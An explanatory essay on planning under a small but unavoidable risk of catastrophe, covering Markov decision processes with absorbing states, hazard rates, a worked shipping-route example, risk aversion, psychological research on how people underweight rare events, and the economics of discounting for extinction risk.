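# Risk-averse yet optimistic decision policies: pursuing long-term goals when a rare catastrophe cannot be ruled out

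## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Planning under uncertainty is the study, in decision theory and computer science, of how to choose actions when the planner knows only how probable their results are. The usual advice is to choose the plan with the best average result or, if there is one definite goal, the plan most likely to reach it. This advice can be unhelpful when every step carries a small chance of irreversible failure. Over enough steps, failure becomes likely and eventually practically certain. If this is true of every available plan, each has practically no chance of succeeding forever, so comparing those chances doesn't help the planner choose.

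*Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control* (Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that outside influences may push towards a wall at any step. (An ω-regular task is, roughly, one defined over an endless run, such as patrolling between two rooms forever.) The robot eventually hits the wall with probability 1 however it steers, so all ways of steering are equally bad by the standard of never hitting it. This standard is inadequate, because a robot that keeps clear of the walls, and turns away at once when it drifts near one, gets more work done before it crashes than a robot that drives along the edge of the room.

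Among policies that are sure to fail eventually, some last far longer than others. In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) simulated a walker made of two legs joined at a hip, with a motor at the hip and a push from the toe. On ground whose height changes at random from step to step, such a walker is sure to fall eventually. When the changes had a standard deviation of 1 cm, a controller tuned only to the general statistics of the ground kept the walker up for about 76 steps on average. A controller that also received the height of the next step kept it up for about 12,000. On smoother ground (0.5 cm), the averages were around ten thousand and more than a billion steps, respectively. These numbers come from a simplified model and a real machine might not match them, but when the gaps are this wide, knowing that every walker eventually falls is not much use.

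### Policies, catastrophes and hazards

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for the robot, each combination of position and heading), a set of actions (turn left, turn right, go straight) and, for each state and action, a known probability for every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

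A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Ehlers and colleagues let it depend on the whole history of the run. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) uses a simpler kind, which depends on the present state and the step number. The horizon is the number of steps over which one judges a plan. That paper uses a finite horizon, while *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) surveys the infinite case. Switching between a finite and an infinite horizon can reverse the ranking of two policies, as an example below shows.

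A catastrophe is an irreversible outcome. The model represents it as an absorbing state, which the process can enter but never leave. Byl and Tedrake treat every fallen posture of their walker as a single absorbing state. If the model has finitely many states and, under a given policy, the process has some chance of reaching the absorbing state from every other state, perhaps over several steps, then it eventually enters the absorbing state with probability 1.

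Treating an event as absorbing is partly a modelling choice. *First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2014) gives the example of tossing a coin until it shows two heads in a row. A player could keep tossing, but anyone who wants to count the tosses it takes to get the pair has to end the game there. Likewise, somebody could pick up a fallen robot. Whether the fall is a catastrophe depends on whether what happens afterwards matters to the planner.

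The hazard is the probability of catastrophe at one step, given survival so far. It usually varies with the state. Suppose the coin has a 1 in 100 chance of landing heads. The chance that the next toss completes the pair is 1 in 100 just after a head and zero just after a tail. Among games still running, the share whose last toss was a head soon settles at about 1%. The overall hazard therefore settles at about 0.0099 × 0.01, or roughly one in ten thousand per toss, and the average wait is about 10,100 tosses. Saglam and Byl point out that many systems with rare failures settle quickly in this way, which is the reason for describing them with a single constant hazard.

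With a constant hazard h, surviving T steps means escaping T times running, so the probability of survival is

(1 − h)^T

If h = 0.01, the chance of surviving 10 steps is 90%, 100 steps 37%, and 1,000 steps about 1 in 23,000. The average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h steps, or 100 here, counting the fatal step. A single run can differ greatly from that average because, as Saglam and Byl show, the standard deviation of the waiting time is nearly as large as its mean when failures are rare.

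Eventual failure can be unlikely even when every step carries some chance of it. If the hazard starts at 0.01 and halves at each step, the hazards sum to 0.02, so the probability of ever failing is at most 2%. Eventual failure is certain only if the hazard stays above some positive number or shrinks so slowly that its running total grows without limit.

Whether a catastrophe is avoidable depends on both the starting point and the goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal. They call dead ends avoidable if at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty from the given start, and unavoidable if every policy runs some risk, as every route up Mount Everest does. The requirement to reach the goal matters because a planner that only minimized the chance of catastrophe would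 often do best by doing nothing, just as a climber can avoid dying on Everest by staying at home.

### A vessel with two routes

Suppose a vessel makes one delivery per trip. The short route takes 1 day, and the vessel sinks with probability 0.001 per trip. The long route takes 2 days, and the probability is 0.0001 per trip. A vessel that sinks fails to make that delivery and all later ones. The risk of sinking on the long route is ten times lower per trip and twenty times lower per day, since the vessel makes half as many trips in the same time.

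The kth delivery takes place only if the vessel survives k trips, which has probability (1 − h)^k. Adding these probabilities over N trips gives the expected number of deliveries:

(1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … + (1 − h)^N = [(1 − h)/h] × [1 − (1 − h)^N]

Over 1,000 days, the short route allows 1,000 trips. The chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1000 = 0.368, so the chance of loss is 63.2%, and the expected number of deliveries is 999 × 0.632, or about 632. The long route allows 500 trips. The chance of surviving them all is 0.9999^500 = 0.951, so the chance of loss is 4.9%, and the expected number of deliveries is 9,999 × 0.0488, or about 488.

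With no time limit, the second bracket in the formula goes to 1 and leaves (1 − h)/h. That comes to 999 deliveries by the short route and 9,999 by the long one. (The average number of trips is 1/h, one more in each case, because it includes the trip on which the vessel sinks.)

| Days allowed | Short route: expected deliveries | Short route: chance of loss | Long route: expected deliveries | Long route: chance of loss |
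|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9.5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 63% | 488 | 4.9% |
| 1,700 | 817 | 82% | 815 | 8.1% |
| 10,000 | 999 | over 99.99% | 3,934 | 39% |
| No limit | 999 | 100% | 9,999 | 100% |

The short route has the higher expected number of deliveries up to about 1,700 days, after which the ranking reverses. An owner who cares only about expected deliveries will therefore take the short route over any shorter period. Over 1,000 days, this means accepting a 63% chance of losing the vessel instead of 4.9%, in return for 144 extra deliveries on average. The calculations above don't show whether the extra deliveries justify the added risk.

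The table compares only policies that stick to one route, but a policy can also switch. If the vessel makes 127 trips by the long route and then uses the short one for the remaining 746 days, it makes about 645 deliveries on average and sinks with probability 53%. That is more deliveries and a lower chance of sinking than if it always takes the short route. Safety is worth the extra day per trip early in the 1,000 days, when sinking would forfeit many future deliveries, but less so towards the end, when few remain.

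### Risk aversion, caution and pessimism

Two owners who agree on every figure in that table can still choose different routes if they differ in risk aversion, which is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines it, for money or any other good measured in numbers, as preferring outcomes that are less spread out around the same average. In the simplest case, a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same average. Mirzanejad and colleagues compare a guaranteed 10 with a 20% chance of 50, which is also worth 10 on average. A risk-averse person takes the guaranteed 10, a risk-seeking person gambles, and a risk-neutral person doesn't mind which.

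People can be risk-averse for different reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, two people each prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. One can't tolerate more than a single cup, while the other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Standard expected utility theory ranks options by their probability-weighted average value to the chooser, so it can represent these preferences only by describing both people as getting less from each further cup. That description seems wrong for the second person.

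Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, therefore treats the attitude to risk as a third factor in choice, alongside utilities (how much each outcome is worth to the person) and probabilities. In her example, a worker can take a dull, secure job worth 4 units of utility or join a start-up. The start-up guarantees at least 1 unit, with an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. Weighting each gain by its probability gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly more than the secure job. A worker who cares more about the worse outcomes might weight each gain by the square of its probability. The start-up is then worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, well below the secure job.

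The worker still thinks that the 80% chance is an 80% chance. On paper his belief looks distorted because Buchak's theory, as *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes it, uses a function to turn probabilities into decision weights.

Pessimism, by contrast, is a belief that bad outcomes are more probable than the evidence supports. Caution is the behaviour of giving up time, money or progress to make a catastrophe less likely. Both risk aversion and pessimism can lead to caution, so one can't infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without also knowing their beliefs. A small planning problem from Mirzanejad and colleagues illustrates this. A planner who gives up some reward for protection ends with a total of 20 in 99% of cases and −110 in the other 1%, an average of 18.7. One who skips protection ends with 40 in 90% of cases and −100 in the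 other 10%, an average of 26. A risk-averse planner may choose protection even when she knows the true probabilities. A risk-neutral planner who knows them would skip it. But if she mistook the 10% chance for 16%, the unprotected plan would seem to average 17.6, less than the 18.7 with protection, and she would choose protection too.

Researchers don't always observe these distinctions. Mirzanejad and colleagues themselves call one common measure of risk, the average payoff within the worst few per cent of outcomes, "inherently pessimistic". But a planner can use this measure without misjudging how likely those outcomes are.

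### What "optimism" means

A policy can be both risk-averse and optimistic if optimism doesn't mean believing that the catastrophe won't happen. For Ehlers and colleagues, a policy is optimistic if it works towards the goal despite the risk of catastrophe and failure comes relatively late. It is risk-averse because, at each stage, it maximises the probability of reaching the next goal. An owner who sends the vessel by the long route with no time limit shows this optimism in planning without misjudging the odds. She knows that the vessel will sink one day and expects it to make 9,999 deliveries first.

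Judging a plan only by the runs in which it succeeds could also pass for optimism, though the habit has a sound use. If climbers on Everest count death as an infinite cost, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank the policies. Kolobov and colleagues first find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the summit, then pick from those the one with the lowest expected cost over the climbs that get there. The order matters because the second step alone would favour the short route for the vessel. Among vessels still afloat after 1,000 days, those on the short route have made 1,000 deliveries and those on the long route 500, but this comparison leaves out the 63% that sank.

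Optimism in learning is different again, because the probabilities are unknown. The learner assumes an uncertain quantity has its most favourable plausible value, acts on that assumption, and corrects the estimate from the results. This encourages trying options that might turn out well. Kolobov and colleagues use a related device to search a model whose probabilities are known. They start from cost estimates that never exceed the true cost, and as the computation continues, the estimates for dead ends grow until those states drop out of the plan. A wrong first estimate in that search wastes some computing time, but a captain who learns a route's hazard by sailing it can lose the vessel through the same mistake.

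## Why people give rare catastrophes too little weight

The vessel's owner knew the chance of sinking on each route, perhaps from a register of past voyages. Most people who face a rare danger have less information. A harbour clerk who watches 100 trips by the short route has a 90% chance of seeing no loss. Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, in which people are told the odds, from decisions from experience, in which they rely on outcomes they have seen. People tend to choose as if a small probability were larger than it is when they are told the odds, but as if it were smaller when they have only their own experience.

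### Stated odds and sampled odds

The best-known account of how people choose from stated odds is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It ranks options much as expected utility theory does, but with a decision weight in place of each probability:

value = w(p₁) × v(x₁) + w(p₂) × v(x₂) + …

Here v(x) is what outcome x is worth to the person, and w(p) is the weight on an outcome with probability p. The weight tends to be higher than the probability when the probability is small, and lower otherwise. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, without asking how likely the outcomes seem, so a weight is not a belief. Weights aren't beliefs in Buchak's theory either, but that theory is about how a rational person may choose, while prospect theory is meant to describe how people do choose.

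Suppose someone must either lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. If every point matters equally to her, she will gamble whenever she gives the large loss a weight below 3/32, or about 0.094. The gamble seems as bad as losing 4.8 points if the weight is 0.15, but only as bad as losing 1.6 if it is 0.05.

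This was one of six problems that Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave to 100 students in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and every click drew an outcome at random from that option. They could click for free as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the problems, so 25 students in each group answered each one. Four of the six problems set a gamble against a sure outcome:

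| Choice | Rare event | Took the gamble: odds stated | Took the gamble: odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

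In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. In the bottom row, which resembles a rare catastrophe, the share who took the gamble was twice as high among those who sampled as among those who read the odds. The other two problems each offered a choice between two gambles. When the options were a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3, 64% of the students who read the odds chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who sampled. When the options were a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

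That figure turned out to be unusually high. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, all from experiments with free sampling. The average gap was 9.7 points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure outcome, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When they chose between two gambles, the gap almost disappeared on this measure, although a measure that compares choices with prospect theory's predictions still showed a smaller gap. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two gambles, so that result depends heavily on them. The result matters for the vessel because both of its routes are gambles, even if the long one is close to a sure outcome by comparison.

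### Small samples

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people stop looking before they see the rare event. The chance of missing it has the same formula as the chance of surviving a run of risky steps. On the short route, the clerk must watch 693 trips for an even chance of seeing a loss. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, do the same calculation for a doctor who judges the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by her own patients. If 2 children in 10,000 have a seizure after the injection, she must give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing one, and 23,024 for a 99% chance.

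Even in samples long enough to include the event, people are more likely to see it too rarely than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% rare event. On average, they see the event twice, which matches its true rate. About 285 people see it exactly twice and 323 see it more often, but 392 see it once or never. Each person chooses based on their own draws, not the group's average.

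The imbalance is much greater for rarer events. If 1,000 clerks each watch a different set of 100 trips by the short route, about 905 see no loss and might become complacent, putting the hazard at zero. The other 95 become very frightened because they see at least one loss, which suggests a hazard of 1 in 100 or more, at least ten times the true figure.

The students in Haifa made few draws, with a median of 15 per problem, or about seven per button, and 78% of the samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. In the larger pool, the median was also low, at 20 draws, and in 36% of cases people chose without having seen every possible outcome.

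People chose quite sensibly given what they had seen. Wulff and colleagues checked how often participants picked the option with the better average in their own draws. The median was 89% when the draws missed at least one possible outcome and 66% when they included every outcome. People who read the odds instead of sampling picked the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Someone who has never seen a loss and chooses the riskier option may be reasoning well from misleading evidence.

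Small samples might also be attractive because they make choices easier. Chance differences between the options are larger in a few draws than in many, and a person who sees one option doing much better has little reason to keep looking. In the pooled data, the averages people had seen differed by about 40%, while the expected values of the options in the description groups differed by 19%.

Small samples don't explain the whole gap, however. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues review, paying people ten times as much raised the typical sample from 11 draws to 33, but a gap of 13 points remained. Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases where the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. Six problems had enough of these cases to analyse separately, and five of those problems still showed a gap.

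It is unclear what produces the rest. One possibility is that people give less weight to a frequency they have seen than to the same number in print, but the evidence is mixed. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses which found that people underweighted rare events relative to the frequencies they had seen, and 14 which found that people overweighted them. There is good support for the narrower claim that people who learn from experience choose as if rare events were less probable than they are.

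Klingebiel and Zhu suggest that part of the gap arises because the two groups have different information. People who are told the probabilities know the true odds, while people who sample outcomes can only estimate them. In two laboratory studies and a review of earlier ones, the researchers found that people who sampled responded more strongly than people who knew the probabilities to how confident they could be that one option was better on average, and that this raised their expected payoffs. If that is right, some of the gap is a reasonable response to uncertainty rather than an error.

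### Recent outcomes

People might also give extra weight to the latest outcomes, a tendency psychologists call recency. A rare event usually isn't among them. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%.

Later studies had mixed results on whether recent outcomes carry more weight. Of the 21 that Wulff and colleagues list, 10 found this recency effect, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early outcomes mattered more. When Wulff and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found recency only where participants decided for themselves when to stop, and not where the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

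So the effect may come from how people decide when to stop sampling. Someone who clicks until one button looks clearly better will often stop just after a run of good outcomes from it. Her last draws will favor the button she chooses even if she remembers every draw equally well. Wulff and colleagues show that such stopping rules can produce recency, though they don't regard the question as settled.

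In these experiments, only the final choice brought a real gain or loss. When every choice does, people react to the latest outcome, at least for a while. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The students took the gamble 77% of the time after a round in which it would have lost them nothing, and 56% of the time after a round with the large loss. In the second half of the game, the gap narrowed to 81% against 74%. Even right after a large loss, the students still chose the gamble more often than not.

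### Overestimating a danger and running it anyway

These students overestimated how likely the large loss was, yet chose as if they underestimated it. In the last 50 rounds, Barron and Yechiam asked them after each choice how likely the large loss was in the next round. The average answer was 27%, while the loss had come up in about 16% of rounds. By that estimate, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, compared with 3 for the safe button, but the students still took it 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated how likely the loss was and chose as if they underweighted it, so the pattern didn't come just from averaging two different groups.

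A second experiment, with 40 students and 400 rounds, gave similar results. Students who thought the loss more likely took the gamble less often, but still far more often than their own estimates would justify.

Wishful thinking can't easily explain this, because students in a third experiment neglected a rare gain just as the others had neglected a rare loss. The 20 students chose between a sure gain of 2.7 points and a 15% chance of 18, which have the same average. They estimated the chance of the large gain at 21%, again too high, yet took the gamble only 19% of the time. Neglecting rare outcomes is very different from optimism in planning, where the vessel's owner counts the eventual loss in full.

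Barron and Yechiam propose that people use different information to judge probabilities than to make choices. When asked for a probability, people easily recall the rare event because it stood out, which raises their estimate. Random error also raises it, since a guess about a small probability has more room to be too high than too low. When choosing, people rely on a few past rounds, which usually don't include the rare event.

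People who have just seen a large loss can judge another less likely and still choose more cautiously. In the first experiment, students put the chance of the large loss at 18% when they had just seen it and at 28% after a round without it. They seem to have felt that another wasn't due yet, but they also became more careful, as the figures above show.

Barron and Yechiam looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by surveying 85 Israeli students in 2002, after a 700-day period in which suicide bombers had struck on 71 days. One group rated how cautious they had been on different days, and the other rated how likely an attack had seemed, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Caution averaged 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a quiet day. But an attack seemed less likely on the day after a fatal one (2.21) than after a quiet day (3.52).

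In reality, an attack was almost twice as likely on the day after another attack, although with so few cases this could be chance (p = 0.06). People's caution may depend more on fear than on estimated probability. The survey can't confirm this, because it included no questions about fear and relied on people's memory of how they had behaved.

People can overestimate a danger and still not avoid it. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which Americans put a smoker's chance of developing lung cancer at 38%, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%, yet smokers in that research felt that the pleasure was worth the risk. People can also stop protecting themselves without any new information. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports that in the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a front panel they could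 detach to deter thieves. Within two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching it, because the small daily effort felt pointless when nobody tried to steal the radio.

### People who know the odds and also see the outcomes

Plonsky and colleagues tested whether stating the probabilities would solve the problem, using a game in which players could read the exact odds and also saw the results of every round. Four people played together for 60 rounds. Players who chose a "reckless" option (they saw only neutral labels) gained 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.22 points. A "responsible" option gave no points and carried no risk unless someone in the group was reckless, in which case the responsible players also had a 2% chance of losing 60 points.

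Players chose the reckless option 91% of the time. This is weak evidence that they gave the catastrophe too little weight, because once one player is reckless, the others do better on average by joining in. Plonsky and colleagues found stronger evidence when they added a third option, modelled on a health app that usually saves its users time. Players who chose the app gained 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 otherwise, and it gave them no protection against other players' recklessness. Whatever the others did, the responsible option had a better average than the app and less risk, so no risk-averse or risk-neutral player had a reason to choose the app. Players chose it 62% of the time, and the share of reckless choices fell to 16%.

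The group without the app had played a month earlier as part of another study, so Plonsky and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 rounds and more time for each decision. In the second experiment, the reckless share was 74% without the app and 14% with it. The two experiments had 312 participants in all.

These results fit the idea that people prefer whatever is better most of the time and neglect the occasional large loss. But Plonsky and colleagues point out that players might instead have chosen the app because it also had the highest possible prize.

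*Underweighting of rare events in strategic games* (Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth, 2025) helps to separate these explanations. Pairs of players played 60 rounds with the full odds on the screen. One player could stay out and get nothing, or enter. If the partner made a particular move, the entrant faced a lottery with a 90% chance of gaining 5 points and a 10% chance of losing 100. If the partner didn't, the entrant lost 5. Entering therefore lost points on average whatever the partner did, but players entered in 63% of rounds.

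In a second version, the lottery usually produced a small loss and very occasionally a prize of 100. Like the original, it was a losing bet, though a slightly better one. If players had been chasing the highest prize, they would have entered this version more often than the original, but they entered in only 32% of rounds. Some may have entered out of kindness, since the partner always did better when they did, but this was equally true of both versions and can't explain the difference.

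Seeing the disaster happen didn't put these players off. They entered in 86 of the 128 rounds (67%) immediately after a loss of 100. A recency effect would have led them to enter less often, and Barron and Yechiam's students were more sensitive to a fresh loss. One weakness is that the researchers had to exclude 34 of the 104 pairs who finished, because at least one player in each pair had been too slow too often.

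Hertwig and Wulff report in their review that when people's experience conflicts with a description of the risk, such as a warning, they often go by experience and sometimes ignore the description altogether. A warning has more effect if it comes before the first decision than if it comes after a series of safe ones. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that uneventful experience may also help explain why early warnings about climate change achieved so little.

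If people respond to what usually happens, one remedy is to make the safe option better on ordinary days. In 2020, managers at an Israeli nursing home repeatedly asked staff to use a contact-tracing app, but about 19% used it on an average day. Plonsky, Roth and Erev advised the managers to let app users enter through a much shorter queue. Daily use rose to about 74% and stayed near that level for the four weeks recorded. This was one workplace with no comparison group, but the increase is hard to explain by a change in how staff saw the risk of infection.

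### Rare dangers that people fear too much

The same research includes many cases where people exaggerate a rare danger, most likely when they have read or heard about it but have no experience of it themselves. A first-time parent who reads about seizures after vaccination may exaggerate the risk, while a doctor who has given the vaccine for years and never seen a seizure may give it too little weight. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that some disagreements between experts and the public arise in this way.

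The wording of a description can add to the effect. People tend to judge a danger more probable when a warning lists its separate forms, such as lung cancer, heart disease and asthma attacks, than when it only mentions "health risks". People can also greatly overestimate a danger without such a list. In a study that Barron and Yechiam cite, teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was about 0.04%.

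Experience can also make people too cautious, if the bad outcome comes early or does serious harm. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones. The cat's mistake lasts because it never goes near another stove to find out that most are safe. People who are complacent about a survivable danger, by contrast, tend to correct their mistake, because they keep taking the risk and eventually see the loss. Hertwig and Wulff also cite evidence that people who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards.

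The caution people feel after a catastrophe often fades. In one study, young drivers drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision. Their risky driving increased again in the third month, though not to its old level. In another study, of 1,300 settlements that had experienced major floods, survivors moved to safer ground, but by the second generation people were moving back towards the river.

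A disaster doesn't always increase concern. Barron and Yechiam mention a study of the housing market around the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that people were willing to pay less to reduce the risk of damage after the earthquake than before it. They may have expected something worse.

People neglect rare catastrophes under some conditions and exaggerate them under others. Neglect is typical when people make the same choice repeatedly and the risky option is slightly better nearly every time. One example is the roughly 800,000 people who live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that someone who has lived there for 20 years can be more than 99.9% sure that the volcano won't erupt tomorrow. That belief is reasonable, but the decision to stay for another 40 years depends on the cumulative risk, which is much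 larger.

### Catastrophes that nobody gets to repeat

None of these experiments involved an irreversible catastrophe. A player who lost 60 or 100 points went on to the next round. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most of this research uses a simplified task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see numerical feedback. A person might neglect a rare loss of a few cents but still take great care to avoid a small chance of death.

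The probabilities were also much higher than those of most catastrophes. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20% as rare, and the rarest event in the experiments described here had a probability of 2%. The vessel's risk of sinking is 0.1% per trip on the short route and 0.01% on the long one. The gap between description and experience grew as events became rarer, but assuming that it keeps growing down to one in ten thousand goes well beyond the data.

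Irreversibility also limits what people can learn from experience. In the laboratory, people who had seen the rare loss at least as often as expected were less willing to gamble. A captain who goes down with his ship can't learn from its loss. Suppose 1,000 captains each set out to make 100 trips by the short route. About 95 die, and the other 905 finish without an accident. If the captains consult only their own experience, all the survivors will think the route safe, however long they go on sailing. A register of the whole fleet would show about 95 losses in 95,200 trips, which gives the true hazard of 0.001 per trip. To judge a danger like this, people have to rely on description, or at least on what has happened to others.

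If the catastrophe has never happened to anyone, there is no register of it either. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description-experience gap doesn't help where people have neither experience nor a usable description. It isn't obvious which way people would err. They might exaggerate the danger after a vivid account of it, or they might fall back on experience of something similar.

South Koreans have lived through more than three decades of North Korean missile tests and threats without a nuclear attack, and most seem to take new ones calmly. But South Korea responded quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, which many observers attribute to its frightening 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. In both cases, people seem to have judged a new danger by an earlier one they had survived.

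## What a chance of ruin does to a planner who maximises expected value

People misjudge rare catastrophes partly because of what they happen to have seen. A planner who maximises expected value and knows the hazard avoids that mistake, but the chance of ruin still changes what she does. She becomes less patient if she can't affect the hazard, and often becomes careful if she can, even though she doesn't dislike risk itself. When every option leads towards ruin, she may gamble instead.

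### A hazard that no action changes

Suppose that at every step a process ends for good with probability h, whatever the planner does. She receives a reward r_t at step t if it is still running, which has probability (1 − h)^t. Her expected total is

r₀ + (1 − h) r₁ + (1 − h)² r₂ + …

This is also the formula for discounting by a factor of 1 − h, in which a planner who faces no danger values a reward a little less for every step she has to wait. *Death and Discounting* (Shwartz, 2021) treats an MDP with discounted costs as equivalent, in general, to a process that lasts for a random, finite time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes the same connection for programs that learn by trial and error, interpreting the discount factor as the probability that a run continues for another step.

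Suppose the vessel's owner can buy a crane that costs as much as five deliveries earn and adds 1% to the earnings of every later delivery. With a hazard of 0.001 per trip, she expects 999 more deliveries, so the crane brings in about ten deliveries' worth and she should buy it. With a hazard of 0.01, she expects 99 more, so the crane brings in only about one delivery's worth and she should keep her money. If the hazard is the same on every route, it gives her no reason to sail more carefully, because the factor (1 − h)^t is the same for every policy.

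A chance of ruin may even make the planner use up a resource faster. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) studies a fishery whose manager wants the highest discounted revenue. With no threat of collapse, she keeps the stock at the level where an extra tonne left in the sea adds to the fish's growth at a rate equal to her discount rate. If the whole stock may collapse at a fixed hazard rate, the extra tonne has to add growth at the discount rate plus the hazard rate, because she may never get to catch it.

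Suppose the stock grows by s(1 − s) a year, where s is the stock as a share of what the sea can hold, and the manager discounts at 5% a year. She keeps the stock at 47.5% of capacity if there is no danger of collapse, and at 37.5% if the hazard of collapse is 20% a year.

The planner fishes harder because a collapse would destroy any fish she had left in the sea. Polasky and colleagues also consider a milder event, which slows the growth of the fish but doesn't kill the existing stock. A fixed hazard of that event doesn't change her harvest beforehand, since she could still sell the fish she had left.

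### What it is worth to reduce a hazard

If each step, including the present one, brings a reward r, the formula above sums to r/h. When h is 0.001, permanently cutting it by 0.0001 raises this total from 1,000r to about 1,111r, a gain of 111r. When h is 0.01, the same cut raises it from 100r to about 101r, a gain of 1r. The planner who faces the greater danger gains less because the remaining hazard will probably end the process soon anyway.

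*High risk, low reward* applies this model to human extinction, with a century as the step, and shows that the result depends on what kind of cut one has in mind. The table gives the gain in expected deliveries for the vessel:

| Cut in the hazard | Hazard 0.001 per trip | Hazard 0.01 per trip |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.0001, on one trip | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| By 0.0001, on every trip | 111 | 1 |
| By a tenth, on one trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
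| By a tenth, on every trip | 111 | 11 |
| To zero, on one trip | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the hazard by a tenth on a single trip gains an expected tenth of a delivery at either hazard level. When the hazard is ten times higher, the cut removes ten times as much risk, but the expected number of future deliveries it protects is ten times smaller. Even making one trip perfectly safe gains only one expected delivery, because the old hazard returns on the next trip.

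In the same model, with a 20% risk of extinction per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as a single century, and permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. Reducing the risk is worth more if each century is more valuable than the last, but the benefit then falls more steeply as the risk rises. If value grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times that value when it is 0.2%.

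All of this assumes a constant hazard. Suppose instead that the vessel must cross a minefield on its next trip, with a hazard of 0.01, and that the hazard is 0.001 on every later trip. Clearing the mines gains 0.01 × 1,000, or ten deliveries, instead of one. A high hazard now is a strong reason to act if safer times will follow. *High risk, low reward* allows for this case but argues that there is little evidence that humanity is in it.

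### The "Paradox of Doom"

According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, economists usually give a benefit less weight for every year it lies ahead, because humanity might not survive to enjoy it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that, under this practice, a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

In each period of the model, everyone faces a constant chance m of dying and a constant chance M that humanity dies out. A selfish person multiplies the value of consumption t periods ahead by (1 − m)^t (1 − M)^t, so both hazards make her impatient in the same way. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself has less reason to be impatient, because they can live on after she dies. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out and her discount factor is 1 − M. M remains because extinction would kill her descendants too.

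Growiec and Prettner repeat the calculation for a social planner and for a "selfish gene", which loses about half of itself at each birth and so still discounts the future somewhat because individuals die. The extinction hazard M counts in full in every version. They conclude that people who come to think M is higher will care less about the future, and so will be less willing to pay for projects that reduce M.

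The claim about impatience follows from the model, but the claim about prevention doesn't, because M is a fixed number that nobody in the model can change. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their argument, an intervention that people believe would lower the risk. That exception covers any prevention project that people would have reason to fund.

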